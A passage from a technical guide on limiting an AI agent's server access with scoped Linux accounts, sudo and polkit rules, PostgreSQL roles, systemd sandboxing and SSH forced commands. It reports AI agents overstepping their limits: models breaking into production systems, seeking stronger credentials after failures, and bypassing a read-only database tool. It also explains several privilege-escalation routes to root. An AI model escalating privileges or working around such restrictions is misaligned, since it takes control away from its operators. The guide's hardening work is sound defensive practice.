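Both studies used simulated tools, and choosing among six of them is much simpler than working in a shell on a real server. Newer models may also behave differently. The repeat tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used the later Sonnet 5.5 to draft its privilege labels. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a current agent would misuse `sudo` on app1. Failures probably have the same effect outside these studies, since PocketOS's agent also looked for a more powerful credential after something failed.

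### What incident reports cannot show

The known incidents can't be used to calculate how often agents with root access or broad tokens cause harm, because nobody knows how many work with such access every day without causing any. The public record of harm is also incomplete. According to Delinea, the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to examine its own evaluations, and Anthropic then disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems. Some of the techniques were as basic as using weak passwords. Those cases might never have become public if Anthropic hadn't looked for them.

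Excess permission is so common that finding it after an incident does not prove it caused the harm. Asking which step would have failed with a narrower permission is more informative. The answer is clear for Shlegeris's desktop but less clear for Hugging Face, where an agent that had already gained root access on 11 machines might have found another route.

Most of the details come from the companies involved or from companies that sell security products, and outsiders can rarely check them. Even careful reports contain errors. Clark says the attack took less than an hour, but the report's timestamps run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, almost 69 minutes. Clark also says the attacker first used the cloud credentials four minutes after stealing them, but the timestamps put that gap at about an hour. Four minutes fits the later gap between fetching the SSH key and logging in with it.

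Early reports can be wrong about who or what was responsible. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, on 16 July, it did not know which model had broken in. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or an openly available one without restrictions. Most of the activity turned out to come from an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing with some of its safeguards switched off.

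## Designing a server account with only the permissions the task needs

An administrator can take root away from `deploy` by deleting one `sudo` rule, but the next release will then fail at the restart, and the quickest repair is to put the rule back. To avoid that, the administrator should first work out what the agent's two duties need, then build accounts with only those permissions.

### What a release and a log check need

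To release a new version, the agent has to:

1. copy the version into a new directory on app1;
2. switch the application to that directory;
3. restart the service;
4. check that the service is running.

To investigate an error, the agent has to read the files in one log directory. It doesn't need to read the database password, change how the service starts, install software or access the files that visitors have uploaded.

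Only the restart needs root privileges. Copying files, switching versions and reading logs need ordinary file permissions. The final check needs no special permission. According to the manual for systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions, read access is generally open to all clients, so `systemctl status webapp.service` works without `sudo`.

Each duty gets its own scoped account, a server account limited to the permissions a stated set of tasks needs. `agent-read` is for reading logs, and `agent-deploy` is for making releases. The application keeps running as `appsvc`, but nobody logs in to that account. An agent logged in as `appsvc` could open the settings file that contains the database password, because the kernel would give its processes the same access as the application's.

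The agent has separate accounts for reading logs and for releases because logs contain text from strangers, which may include planted instructions. If the agent follows one while holding only the key for `agent-read`, it cannot install anything. If its container holds both keys, a planted instruction could still lead to a bad release. The developer therefore has to run log checks and releases as separate sessions, each with only its own key, much like the separate agent per task that Zhang and colleagues propose.

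An administrator can create the accounts with four commands, the last two of which set up a group for reading logs:

```
useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash agent-read
useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash agent-deploy
groupadd applog
usermod --append --groups applog agent-read
```

Both accounts have an ordinary shell, although the SSH server can run a forced command in its place.

### Owners, groups and modes

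Administrators usually write permission bits as digits. Read permission counts as 4, write as 2 and execute as 1. The last three digits are the sums for the owner, the group and everyone else, so mode 0640 means the same as `-rw-r-----`.

| Path on app1 | Owner | Group | Mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/webapp` | root | root | 0755 | Only root can replace the directories inside |
| `/srv/webapp/releases` | agent-deploy | agent-deploy | 0755 | `agent-deploy` adds versions, which `appsvc` can run but not change |
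| `/var/lib/webapp` | appsvc | appsvc | 0700 | Only the application can open visitors' uploads |
| `/var/log/webapp` | appsvc | applog | 2750 | The application writes logs and `agent-read` reads them |
| `/etc/webapp` | root | root | 0755 | Only root can add or replace settings files |
| `/etc/webapp/settings.conf` | root | appsvc | 0640 | The application can read its database password but not change the file |
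| `/etc/systemd/system/webapp.service` | root | root | 0644 | Only root decides what the service runs, and as which user |

Root can still open everything in the table. Each version has its own subdirectory in `releases`, and a symbolic link there named `current` points to the version in use. To release a version, the agent adds a subdirectory and points the link to it. To undo a release, the agent points the link back to the previous version and restarts the service.

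The owner of a directory matters as much as the owner of the files in it, because an account that can write to a directory can usually rename or delete any file there, whatever the file's mode. If `agent-deploy` owned `/etc/webapp`, it couldn't read `settings.conf`, but it could rename the file and create a new `settings.conf` in its place.

The leading 2 in the log directory's mode makes new files take the directory's group, so `agent-read` can read each new log file as long as the application creates its logs with group read permission. The log file in the earlier example belonged to the group `adm`, which Debian and Ubuntu use for system logs in general, including records of who has logged in. The new group `applog` gives access only to this application's logs.

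### A sudo rule for one restart

This rule lets `agent-deploy` restart the application:

`agent-deploy app1 = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart webapp.service`

It has the same fields as the old rule for `deploy`, but with narrower values. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of the official manual for `sudo` rules, explains how `sudo` reads each one:

- `agent-deploy` is the account that may use the rule.
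- `app1` is the host where the rule applies, which matters when several servers share one configuration file.
- `(root)` is the user that the command runs as. A request to run it as `postgres` fails.
- `NOPASSWD:` removes the password prompt, as in the old rule.
- `/usr/bin/systemctl restart webapp.service` is the full path of the program, followed by its arguments. If a rule gives arguments, the user's must match them. If it gives only a program, the user may add any arguments at all.

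Sudo matches the rule literally, so the restart command from the first example, `sudo systemctl restart webapp`, now fails: the rule has the full name `webapp.service`. The agent's instructions should include the exact command, since an avoidable error could lead the agent to try something more powerful.

A narrow `sudo` rule doesn't cancel a broad one, so `agent-deploy` can still run everything if it belongs to the group `sudo` or `wheel`, to which many distributions give full rights. The administrator has to check the new account's groups, delete the old rule for `deploy` and remove the agent's key from that account. The administrator can edit the rules safely with `visudo`, which checks the syntax before saving. `sudo` skips any file in `/etc/sudoers.d` whose name contains a dot or ends in `~`.

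### How a narrow rule becomes a broad one

Suppose the administrator wants the agent to be able to start and stop the application too, and replaces `restart` with an asterisk:

`/usr/bin/systemctl * webapp.service`

`sudo` compares the arguments as a single string, and the asterisk matches any characters, including spaces. The rule therefore also permits `systemctl stop postgresql webapp.service`, which stops the database, and `systemctl edit webapp.service`, which opens an editor as root and lets the agent change the service to run any program as any user. Separate rules for `start`, `stop` and `restart` would avoid both problems.

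Arch Linux's manual gives a similar example, in which a rule for `/bin/cat /var/log/messages*` also permits `cat /var/log/messages /etc/shadow`, which prints the file of password hashes. Since version 1.9.10, `sudo` has accepted regular expressions, which can exclude spaces. Sudo (2022) recommends them for this reason, although its author dislikes them because they are easy to get wrong and hard to read a day later.

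Even the pattern `^/var/log/webapp/[^/[:space:]]+$`, which would limit `cat` to one file in the application's log directory, isn't safe. `appsvc` owns the directory, so a faulty or malicious version of the application could create a link there named `x.log` that points to `/etc/shadow`, and `sudo cat` would follow it as root. Membership of `applog` avoids this problem because `cat` then runs as `agent-read`, and the kernel checks whether `agent-read` may open the link's target.

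Some administrators allow `ALL` commands and then exclude dangerous ones with an exclamation mark, as in `ALL, !SHELLS`. A user can get round this by copying a shell to a new name and running the copy, so the manual describes such exclusions as "advisory at best".

Scripts are often better than complicated patterns, and the manual recommends them for anything non-trivial. But `agent-deploy` has root if it can write to a script that it may run as root, to the directory that contains the script, or to any file that the script executes. Root should own the script and every directory above it. A `sudo` rule can also include a checksum of the script, but the manual warns that a user with write access may be able to swap the file between the check and the run. `sudo` normally gives a command a minimal set of environment variables, because variables can change what a program does. The `SETENV` tag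 lets the user override that, and a rule for `ALL` commands implies the tag.

Many harmless-looking programs can start other programs. The pager `less`, which shows text one screen at a time, opens a shell when the user types `!sh`. If `less` runs as root, so does the shell. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-26604*, versions of systemd before 247 didn't use `less`'s secure mode, so a user allowed to run `systemctl status` through `sudo` could open a root shell when the output was long enough to start the pager. An agent that runs one command over SSH normally has no terminal, so no pager starts, but it can request a terminal with `ssh -t`. `systemctl status` works without `sudo`, so the agent's account doesn't need a `sudo` rule for it.

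`sudo` has two tags for programs that can run other programs. `NOEXEC` stops a program from running others, and `INTERCEPT` checks each new command against the rules. Neither prevents an editor running as root from overwriting `/etc/sudoers`, because that doesn't require a second program. `sudoedit` is safer for editing a single file because it runs the editor as the ordinary user on a temporary copy, then replaces the original. However, an agent that can edit `webapp.service` through `sudoedit` can still make the service run as root.

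### The same permission in polkit

polkit is a service that decides whether an unprivileged program may ask a privileged one to do something. When `agent-deploy` runs `systemctl restart webapp.service` without `sudo`, `systemctl` sends the request to systemd, which asks polkit. By default, systemd requires an administrator to authenticate. A file in `/etc/polkit-1/rules.d` can make an exception:

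```js
polkit.addRule(function(action, subject) {
  if (subject.user == "agent-deploy" &&
      action.id == "org.freedesktop.systemd1.manage-units" &&
      action.lookup("verb") == "restart" &&
      action.lookup("unit") == "webapp.service") {
    return polkit.Result.YES;
  }
});
```

A unit is anything systemd manages, such as a service. If all four conditions hold, polkit allows the request. Otherwise the function returns nothing, and polkit tries the next rule, using the default if no rule decides.

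Leaving out the condition on the unit would be a serious mistake because the action `manage-units` also covers temporary services. The caller chooses the command for such a service, and it runs as root unless the caller specifies another user. In Red Hat's issue tracker, a developer describes `run0`, a tool for becoming root, as little more than a request to start a temporary service. In *Starting transient services securely from other service without root*, Šraier (2022) wanted a polkit rule that would limit what a temporary service could do, but doubted that anybody could write one.

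The condition on the verb also matters because the change to systemd's *core* that introduced these details lists ten verbs, including `stop`, `kill` and `set-property`. Some older systems do not supply the details at all, as Pilcher (2019) found on CentOS 7 in *org.freedesktop.systemd1.manage-units*. On those systems the rule above never matches, so the restart fails, but the rule grants no dangerous permissions.

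The polkit manual warns against using `AUTH_ADMIN_KEEP` in rules like this one, although it may seem stricter than `YES` because it asks for an administrator's password. After one successful check, polkit accepts the same action from the same program for a short time, such as five minutes, without asking again, even if the details differ. A password typed to approve a restart of the web application could then also approve stopping the database.

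With polkit, `systemctl` runs as `agent-deploy`, so a pager or editor that it starts does not have root's permissions. The `sudo` rule is shorter, and a reviewer can see at once which command it permits. By default, `sudo` also logs both successful and failed attempts. Either works for app1, so there is no reason to configure both.

### Permissions that amount to root

An account with no `sudo` rules can still be able to become root. The best-known case is an account in the `docker` group. Docker's background program always runs as root, and members of the group can send it commands. Docker warns that membership "grants root-level privileges to the user". People often add a deploy account to the group so that a release script can restart containers without `sudo`, perhaps without knowing that this gives the account root-level privileges. A member of `docker` can become root in the same way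 as the agent that broke into Hugging Face.

| Permission | How an account can use it to become root |
|---|---|
| Membership of `docker` | Start a container that mounts the server's disk, then change any file on it |
| Membership of `disk` | Read and write the disk directly, which bypasses file permissions |
| `sudo` rights to install any package | Install a package whose setup script runs as root |
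| Write access to a script that root runs on a schedule | Add a command and wait |
| polkit's `manage-unit-files` permission | Enable a service file that the account wrote, which systemd starts as root at the next boot |

If the application on app1 ran in a container, `agent-deploy` still wouldn't need to be in the `docker` group. A `sudo` rule for a root-owned script that restarts one named container would be enough. Docker can also run without root, in which case anyone who controls it can do only what Docker's own account can do.

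### Whoever writes the code has the account that runs it

With these accounts, `agent-deploy` cannot open `settings.conf`, but it can install a version of the application that opens the file and writes the password to the log. After the restart, that version runs as `appsvc`, which has permission to read the file. The agent can do this without logging in as `appsvc` or breaking any rule.

In general, an account that can write code can indirectly do whatever the account that runs the code can do. `agent-deploy` can therefore do everything `appsvc` can, including everything the application can do to its database. This applies to libraries, plug-ins and start-up scripts as well as the main program. If root runs anything from `releases`, such as a nightly clean-up script that came with the application, `agent-deploy` can become root. A service file can also make root run this code, because systemd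 runs a command with full privileges if it is prefixed with a plus sign, even when the rest of the service runs as `appsvc`.

No choice of file modes removes this problem, because the purpose of a release is to change what `appsvc` runs. The new accounts are still much better than the old one, because `agent-deploy` can't read the secrets of other applications on app1, change the `sudo` rules or add a key to root's account. The new accounts also protect well against accidents. If the agent runs `psql` against the wrong database or tries to delete the wrong directory, the command runs as `agent-deploy` and can't damage the data. The agent could damage the data only by putting the harmful operation into the application and releasing it.

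That protects less well against prompt injection, because an attacker can ask for such a release. It also may not stop an agent that is determined to finish its task. An administrator can reduce the remaining risk by controlling which code the agent may install and limiting what `appsvc` can do.

### Installing only signed builds

`agent-deploy` does not need write access to the application's code to release it. A separate build server can compile each approved version, pack it into one file and sign that file with a private key that is not on the laptop or app1. app1 has only the public key, which is enough to check signatures.

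A new account, `installer`, then takes over the `releases` directory, and this rule replaces the agent's write access:

`agent-deploy app1 = (installer) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/bin/install-webapp ^[0-9]+[.][0-9]+[.][0-9]+$`

The agent may now run one script, with a version number such as `2.4.1` as its only argument. The script runs as `installer`, so a bug in it would give the agent control of the application's code but not root. A release has these steps:

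1. The agent uploads the signed file to a directory for incoming packages.
2. It runs `sudo -u installer /usr/local/bin/install-webapp 2.4.1`.
3. The script copies the file to a directory where only `installer` can write.
4. It checks the signature on the copy, and that the signed version number is the one the agent requested.
5. It unpacks the copy into `releases` and changes the `current` link.
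6. The agent restarts the service with the existing `sudo` rule.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the script checked the uploaded file and copied it afterwards, the agent could replace the file in between.

A signature also stays valid after someone finds a security flaw in the signed release, so the agent, or an attacker directing it, could reinstall that flawed release later. The script can prevent this by rejecting releases below a minimum version number, although that also limits how far the team can roll back after a bad release.

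Signing helps only if the agent cannot decide what the build server signs. An agent that can merge its own changes into the main branch, or edit the build server's instructions, can get a valid signature for anything. Somebody else has to review the changes carefully enough to notice a line that copies a password to a log. The team also can no longer have the agent fix a fault directly on app1, which may be the strongest reason teams don't work this way.

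### A database role that cannot drop tables

The application's database account, which PostgreSQL calls a role, limits the harm that code running as `appsvc` can do. Many small applications use one role both to create their tables during installation and to read and write them in daily use.

According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, a new object normally belongs to the role that created it, and the right to change or destroy the object comes with ownership. An administrator can't keep the role as owner and take away only its right to drop tables. As Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the manual for version 12, explains, nobody can grant or revoke that right on its own. The solution is a different owner:

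```sql
CREATE ROLE webapp_owner LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE webapp_run LOGIN;
CREATE SCHEMA webapp AUTHORIZATION webapp_owner;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA webapp TO webapp_run;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE webapp_owner IN SCHEMA webapp
  GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON TABLES TO webapp_run;
```

A schema is a named group of tables. `webapp_owner` owns the schema and creates the tables in it. `webapp_run`, whose password is in `settings.conf`, can read, add, change and delete rows, but cannot drop or alter a table. The last command covers only tables that `webapp_owner` creates later. The administrator has to transfer ownership of existing tables to `webapp_owner` and grant `webapp_run` the four privileges on them separately. If a table numbers its rows automatically, `webapp_run` may also need a privilege on the counter.

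`webapp_run` must not own the schema either. *DROP TABLE can be issued by schema owner* (Derrick, 2011) showed that a schema's owner could drop a table that belonged to another role, but the database's owner could not. `webapp_run` also should not be a member of `webapp_owner`, because members inherit the owner's rights.

These roles protect the structure of the database better than its contents. `webapp_run` can't drop the customers table or empty it with `TRUNCATE`, which is a separate privilege, but it can still remove every row with `DELETE FROM customers`. If the application never deletes from a table, such as a list of payments, the administrator can withhold `DELETE` and perhaps `UPDATE` on that table. For tables that need both privileges, recovery depends on backups.

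Some releases change the tables, for example by adding a column. The script that makes the change has to run as `webapp_owner`, so whoever writes it can do anything that role can. If the release process automatically ran such scripts from the agent's own files, the separate role would protect nothing. The developer can run them by hand, or a script on app1 can run them from signed packages that a reviewer has already seen.

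If a release fails because `webapp_run` can't alter a table, the agent can no longer use root to grant the missing permission. It has to report the failure instead, so some releases have to wait for a person.

### Restricting the service itself

systemd can limit what the application does even when its code is malicious. These lines in `webapp.service` restrict the service:

```ini
[Service]
User=appsvc
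ExecStart=/srv/webapp/releases/current/bin/webapp
NoNewPrivileges=yes
ProtectSystem=strict
ProtectHome=yes
PrivateTmp=yes
ReadWritePaths=/var/lib/webapp /var/log/webapp
```

`NoNewPrivileges` stops the application from gaining permissions through programs such as `sudo`. `ProtectSystem=strict` makes almost the whole file system read-only for the service, and `ReadWritePaths` lists the exceptions. `ProtectHome` hides users' home directories, and `PrivateTmp` gives the service its own temporary directories.

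ArchWiki rates systemd sandboxing settings by how much they help and how likely they are to break a service. `NoNewPrivileges` has a high impact and a low risk. `ProtectSystem=strict` has a very high impact and a very high risk, so the team should test it before using it on a live server. A draft Fedora Project policy would require `PrivateTmp`, `ProtectHome` and `ProtectSystem` for nearly all services, and would require network-facing services to run as an ordinary user where possible.

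The application needs no direct contact with other machines if PostgreSQL and the program that passes it visitors' requests both run on app1. In that case, `IPAddressDeny=any` and `IPAddressAllow=localhost` stop a malicious version of the application from sending data directly to an outside host. That version could still put the data in a web page or a log, and it could still read the database password, which the application needs to work.

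systemd applies these settings to the web application and the processes it starts. They do not affect the agent's own session, because the SSH server starts the agent's shell. Root owns the service file, so `agent-deploy` cannot remove the settings.

SELinux and AppArmor add mandatory access control. With ordinary permissions, the owner of a file can open it to everybody by changing its mode. Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes a policy that owners cannot override, and the kernel allows an operation only if both the policy and the ordinary permissions permit it. The policy can also restrict processes running as root. AppArmor gives a program a profile that lists by path the files it may use. SELinux labels processes and files, and its rules determine which labels may interact.

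For the web application, a policy could forbid starting a shell or reading anything outside its own directories. Such a policy partly overlaps with the systemd settings but can specify much more precisely which files and programs the application may use. systemd can apply an AppArmor profile to a service with the `AppArmorProfile=` setting, listed in CS50's *systemd.directives*.

A policy could also cover the agent's session, and would then still apply if the agent became root. Distributions commonly leave ordinary SSH logins unrestricted even when SELinux or AppArmor is on, so the administrator has to assign `agent-read` and `agent-deploy` to a restricted SELinux user or give their sessions an AppArmor profile, then test that releases and log checks still work. For a small application on one server, correct file ownership and the single `sudo` rule should come first, since a mistake in either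 could give the agent root.

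## Limiting an SSH login to fixed commands

`agent-deploy` needs only a few commands, but its login opens an ordinary shell, where the agent can run any installed program and read any world-readable file on app1. The SSH server can block access to that shell with a forced command, which it runs instead of whatever the client requested.

### Options for a key, settings for an account

An administrator can restrict a login in two places. Options at the start of a key's line in `authorized_keys` apply only to logins with that key. Settings in the server's configuration file, `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`, can apply to an account however it logs in.

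| Restriction | Where it goes | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| `restrict` | Key's line | Forwarding, terminals and the start-up script `~/.ssh/rc` | Any command |
| `command="…"` | Key's line | Every command except the named one | Forwarding, and logins with other keys |
| `from="…"` | Key's line | Logins from unlisted addresses | Anything from a listed address |
| `expiry-time="…"` | Key's line | Logins with this key after a set time | Anything before that time |
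| `ForceCommand` | Configuration file | Every command except the named one, whichever key the client uses | Forwarding |
| `DisableForwarding` | Configuration file | All forwarding | Any command |
| `ChrootDirectory` with `internal-sftp` | Configuration file | Everything except forwarding and file transfers within one directory | Changing or deleting files there |

Forwarding means sending other traffic, such as a database connection, through the SSH connection. OpenSSH has separate options to block each kind of forwarding, but `restrict` is safer because, according to OpenBSD, it will also include any restrictions added in later versions. Miller (2016) added `DisableForwarding` to the server's settings for the same reason.

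The `from` option might have stopped the intruder in Sysdig's case, but it does not stop an agent that connects from the developer's address. The server reads `expiry-time` in its own time zone unless the value ends in `Z`, for UTC, so leaving out the `Z` can shift the expiry by several hours.

### The settings on app1

These lines go at the end of `sshd_config`:

```
Match User agent-*
    AuthenticationMethods publickey
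    AuthorizedKeysFile /etc/ssh/authorized_keys/%u
    DisableForwarding yes
    PermitTTY no

Match User agent-deploy
    ForceCommand /usr/local/bin/agent-dispatch

Match User agent-upload
    ForceCommand internal-sftp
    ChrootDirectory /srv/upload
```

The settings below a `Match` line apply only to the logins it describes. The first block applies to all three accounts. It requires a key, turns off forwarding and terminals, and moves the list of keys to a root-owned directory. The server replaces `%u` with the account's name.

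According to *sshd_config(5)*, when several matching `Match` blocks contain the same setting, only the first one applies. A block higher in the file could therefore override `ForceCommand` for `agent-deploy`. A block also continues until the next `Match` line or the end of the file, so a general setting added later at the bottom would apply only to `agent-upload`.

The agent sends signed packages to app1 through a new account, `agent-upload`, because `agent-deploy` can no longer receive files. `ChrootDirectory` makes `/srv/upload` appear to be the top of the file system, and `internal-sftp` is a file-transfer program built into the SSH server. The server does not start a shell for `internal-sftp`, as Pogner (2025), in *[PATCH] documentation changes for no-pty and force-command*, points out, so the account's shell can be `/bin/false`, which only exits. Root must own `/srv/upload` and every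 directory above it, and no other account may have write access to them. A user who owned the top directory could replace `/etc` and supply a false list of accounts, as a contributor explains in *chroot directory ownership* on the openssh-unix-dev mailing list. The agent uploads to a subdirectory, `incoming`, which `agent-upload` owns.

If the ownership is wrong, the server refuses the login. The client may show only "Connection reset by peer", according to SUSE, while the bad directory's name appears in the server's log.

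### A dispatcher for four requests

A key or account can have only one forced command, but that command can be a script that chooses between several actions. O'Reilly's *5.19. Running root Commands via SSH* describes this design for a key that logs in as root. With such a key, a mistake in the script can give the key's user full root access. On app1 the script runs as the agent's own account, so a mistake gives the agent only that account's permissions.

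This is `/usr/local/bin/agent-dispatch`, which belongs to root:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
export PATH=/usr/bin:/bin LC_ALL=C
request=${SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND:-}
release='^release ([0-9]+[.][0-9]+[.][0-9]+)$'
logs='^logs ([1-9][0-9]{0,2})$'

if [[ $request =~ $release ]]; then
  sudo -n -u installer /usr/local/bin/install-webapp "${BASH_REMATCH[1]}" &&
  sudo -n /usr/bin/systemctl restart webapp.service
elif [[ $request == rollback ]]; then
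  sudo -n -u installer /usr/local/bin/rollback-webapp &&
  sudo -n /usr/bin/systemctl restart webapp.service
elif [[ $request == status ]]; then
  systemctl --no-pager --lines=0 status webapp.service
elif [[ $request =~ $logs ]]; then
  tail -n "${BASH_REMATCH[1]}" /var/log/webapp/app.log
else
  echo 'Refused. Use: release X.Y.Z, rollback, status, logs N' >&2
  exit 1
fi
```

`release` takes a version number, and `logs` takes a number of lines from 1 to 999. `rollback` takes no argument. It runs a second small script as `installer`, which points the `current` link back to the previous version unless that version is below the permitted minimum. It needs its own `sudo` rule, in which the empty quotation marks forbid arguments:

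`agent-deploy app1 = (installer) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/bin/rollback-webapp ""`

`agent-read` uses the same script through an option on its key's line, in the file `/etc/ssh/authorized_keys/agent-read`:

`restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/agent-dispatch",from="203.0.113.7" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... log-check`

Each account can use only some of the requests. `agent-read` has no `sudo` rules, so `release` and `rollback` fail for that account. `agent-deploy` is not in the group `applog`, so `logs` fails. This keeps text from strangers, which the logs can contain, out of the session that can install software. For the same reason, `--lines=0` omits the recent log lines that `systemctl status` can add.

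*Scoped privileged-command key (SSH forced-command allowlist)* describes a similar script for an agent that manages virtual machines. The script checks every argument separately, and each change needs approval beforehand.

### One accepted request and one refused

Suppose the agent has uploaded version 2.4.1 and runs `ssh agent-deploy@app1 'release 2.4.1'`.

1. The client sends the text `release 2.4.1` to the server as its command.
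2. The server puts that text in the environment variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND` and has the account's shell run the dispatcher instead.
3. The text matches the pattern for a release. Bash, the shell that runs the script, stores the part that matched the parentheses, `2.4.1`.
4. `sudo` compares `2.4.1` with the pattern in its own rule and starts the installer, which checks the package's signature.
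5. If the installation succeeds, the dispatcher restarts the service. The agent receives the output and an exit code.

Suppose the agent sends `release 2.4.1; cat /etc/passwd`. In an ordinary login, the shell would treat the semicolon as a separator and run both commands. The dispatcher compares the whole text with its patterns, and the release pattern requires the text to end after the third number. Nothing matches, so the dispatcher prints its message and exits without installing version 2.4.1.

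The agent gets the same refusal if it asks for an interactive shell or tries to transfer a file, because a forced command replaces those requests too. The refusal message lists the valid requests so that the agent can correct a mistake instead of looking for a workaround.

### Three ways around a forced command

**Passing the request to a shell.** A shorter script might check only that the request begins with `release` and then run `eval "$SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND"`. `eval` treats the text as shell code, so it also runs any command added after a semicolon. `bash -c "install-webapp $version"` has the same flaw if the script hasn't checked `$version`. A check with `grep` can fail less obviously. `grep` tests one line at a time, so it would accept a request with a valid first line and anything on the second, while Bash's `=~` tests the whole text. The patterns should also rule out arguments that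 begin with a hyphen, since many programs read those as options.

Environment variables set by the client can cause problems before the dispatcher starts. For example, if the client could set `BASH_ENV`, Bash would first run the file that the variable names. By default, the SSH server accepts no variables from the client except the terminal type, and the administrator should check what any other variable does before allowing it with `AcceptEnv`.

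**Editing the account's own files.** An account can normally edit its own `authorized_keys` file, so an agent that finds any way to write to it can add a key without options. `ForceCommand` would still apply to that key, but a restriction set only by `command="…"` on the old key's line would not. Setting `AuthorizedKeysFile /etc/ssh/authorized_keys/%u` prevents this if root owns the directory and its files. An ArchWiki example, written to make keys work with `ChrootDirectory`, lists the user's own file after the root-owned one. If that example were copied to app1, the server would again accept keys that the agent added to its own file.

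The server runs a forced command through the account's login shell, and on common Linux distributions Bash reads `~/.bashrc` first. Anyone who can edit that file can therefore run commands before the dispatcher starts. Neither `agent-read` nor `agent-deploy` needs to write to its home directory, so root can own both directories and the start-up files in them.

The dispatcher can't block forwarding, because it never runs if a client connects without requesting a command. If app1 allowed forwarding, `ssh -N -L 5432:localhost:5432 agent-deploy@app1` would connect a port on the laptop to PostgreSQL on app1. The agent would still need a database password, but it would have reached a service that the firewall hides. Setting `MaxSessions` to 0 doesn't help, because it blocks shells and commands but still permits forwarding. Miller (2015) explains that a server cannot reliably tell a client that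 will never run a command from one that is slow to start, so the administrator has to turn forwarding off separately.

The settings that do this have had bugs. OpenSSH 10.0 fixed `DisableForwarding`, which had failed to turn off forwarding for ssh-agent and for X11, the system that displays graphical programs. The setting also failed to override `PermitTunnel yes`, which lets a client create a virtual network link, and OpenSSH (2026) fixed this in version 10.4, released in July. `restrict` had a similar gap, which OpenSSH (2026) addressed in August with version 10.5, and a separate fault, which OpenSSH (2026) fixed in October. The last three bugs affect only servers where somebody has turned on `PermitTunnel`, which is off by default.

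A version number alone doesn't show whether a server has a fix. Debian's *CVE-2025-32728* lists the first `DisableForwarding` fix in a package still numbered 9.2. Prompt updates matter more than they used to because AI agents now find the same bugs independently. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) quotes Miller as saying this sometimes happens within hours.

### Why a list of permitted programs is weaker

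Many developers would rather keep the shell and filter the agent's commands. In an *Ask HN* post on the forum Hacker News, the user nico describes reviewing every command that Claude Code runs over SSH, many of them repetitive. The user wanted to approve `ls`, `grep`, `cat` and `tail` in advance, but not `rm`, `mv` or `chmod`.

Such a list limits which programs the agent can run but puts few limits on what it can do with them. `cat` prints any file the account can read, including a saved database password like the one in Sysdig's case. If a shell interprets the line, `cat new.conf > old.conf` overwrites a file. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them with `-delete` and run other programs with `-exec`. To approve ten such programs, a reviewer would have to know all their options, every file the account can open and the ways a shell can combine the programs. By contrast, the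 dispatcher is about 20 lines long, and its `logs` request can open only one file, whatever number the agent supplies.

Blocking dangerous programs is weaker still, since an agent that can run Python can delete a file without `rm`. GetPochi's *How to Give Coding Agents Access to SSH and Databases* describes an agent that had a read-only database tool but also had shell access, so it wrote its own script to update the database. GetPochi makes a coding agent and gives few details, but the account fits what agents did in the better-documented incidents.

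Some filters run on the developer's machine. One helper for Claude Code, listed by Ecosyste.ms, rejects direct `ssh` commands and sends the rest through a script that refuses `rm`, `sudo` and redirection to files. According to its documentation, everything else is left to the server's own settings. The helper can catch mistakes and save the developer some prompts. But the server does not enforce the helper's rules, so an agent that opened a connection from inside a test program, much like the one in Alderson's example, could use the key without the filter.

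A filter on the server avoids that problem. Debian packages one called `authprogs`, which runs as a forced command and checks each request against a configuration file. Its rules can also depend on the key and the client's address. A rule for one exact command is as narrow as a request in the dispatcher, but a rule that permits `cat` with any argument relies on file permissions for nearly all its protection.

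### Diagnosing a fault nobody expected

An agent limited to four requests can investigate only the problems that somebody foresaw. Suppose visitors to the web application see errors. `status` shows that the service is running, and the newest line from `logs` is an hour old. The application can't write to its log because the disk is full. Running `df` would show this, but the agent isn't allowed to run it. The developer could add a `disk` request, though probably only after finding the cause by hand. GetPochi warns that forced commands can make debugging harder and that the tools may need constant updating. A team that tires of this may restore the agent's shell access.

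A separate read-only login avoids some of that pressure. When a fault needs investigation, the developer creates a new key, and the administrator adds a second line to the key file for `agent-read`:

`restrict,from="203.0.113.7",expiry-time="202612051800Z" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... diagnosis`

This line has no `command` option, so the key opens an ordinary shell until 18:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The configuration file has no `ForceCommand` for `agent-read` because that would apply to this key too. The agent can now use `df` to find the full disk, `ps` to list processes and `grep` to search the whole log. It cannot open the settings file or visitors' uploads, delete the files that fill the disk, or restart the service. It reports what it found to the developer, who makes the repair. Faults caused by the database or the uploaded files still need a person from the start.

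"Read-only" here applies only to the application's files. The agent can still write to temporary directories and connect to other hosts from app1. Disabling SSH forwarding does little to restrict this key, because a user with a shell can run their own forwarding program. As with any log check, the agent's container should hold no other key.

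## How SSH certificates work

For each new diagnosis key, somebody has to add a line to a file on app1 and delete it later to keep the file readable. This is little work on one server, but a company with ten servers and four agent keys may have 40 such lines. If somebody steals a key, an administrator has to remove its line from every server. A server that is switched off that day may still accept the key a month later.

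To issue an SSH certificate, a certificate authority (CA) signs a user's public key together with the conditions for its use. The CA consists of a signing key and the service that uses it. Each server that trusts the CA stores the CA's public key once and can then check any certificate the CA signs, without storing a copy of the user's key.

The developer still creates a key pair, and the CA needs only the public key. A stolen certificate is useless without the private key, because the client must sign the session's data with that key, just as in an ordinary key-based login.

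OpenSSH has supported certificates since 2010. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft Internet standard, describes them and lists eight other programs and libraries that support them, including PuTTY. With only one server, the developer benefits less from central trust than from each certificate's conditions, which can differ from one login to the next without editing anything on app1.

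### The fields of a certificate

The format consists of 14 fields. The last column shows their values in a certificate that lets the agent make one release on app1.

| Field | Contents | Value for the release |
|---|---|---|
| Key type | The algorithm of the user's key | An Ed25519 certificate |
| Nonce | Random bytes chosen by the CA | 32 random bytes |
| Public key | The key that the CA is certifying | The agent's public key |
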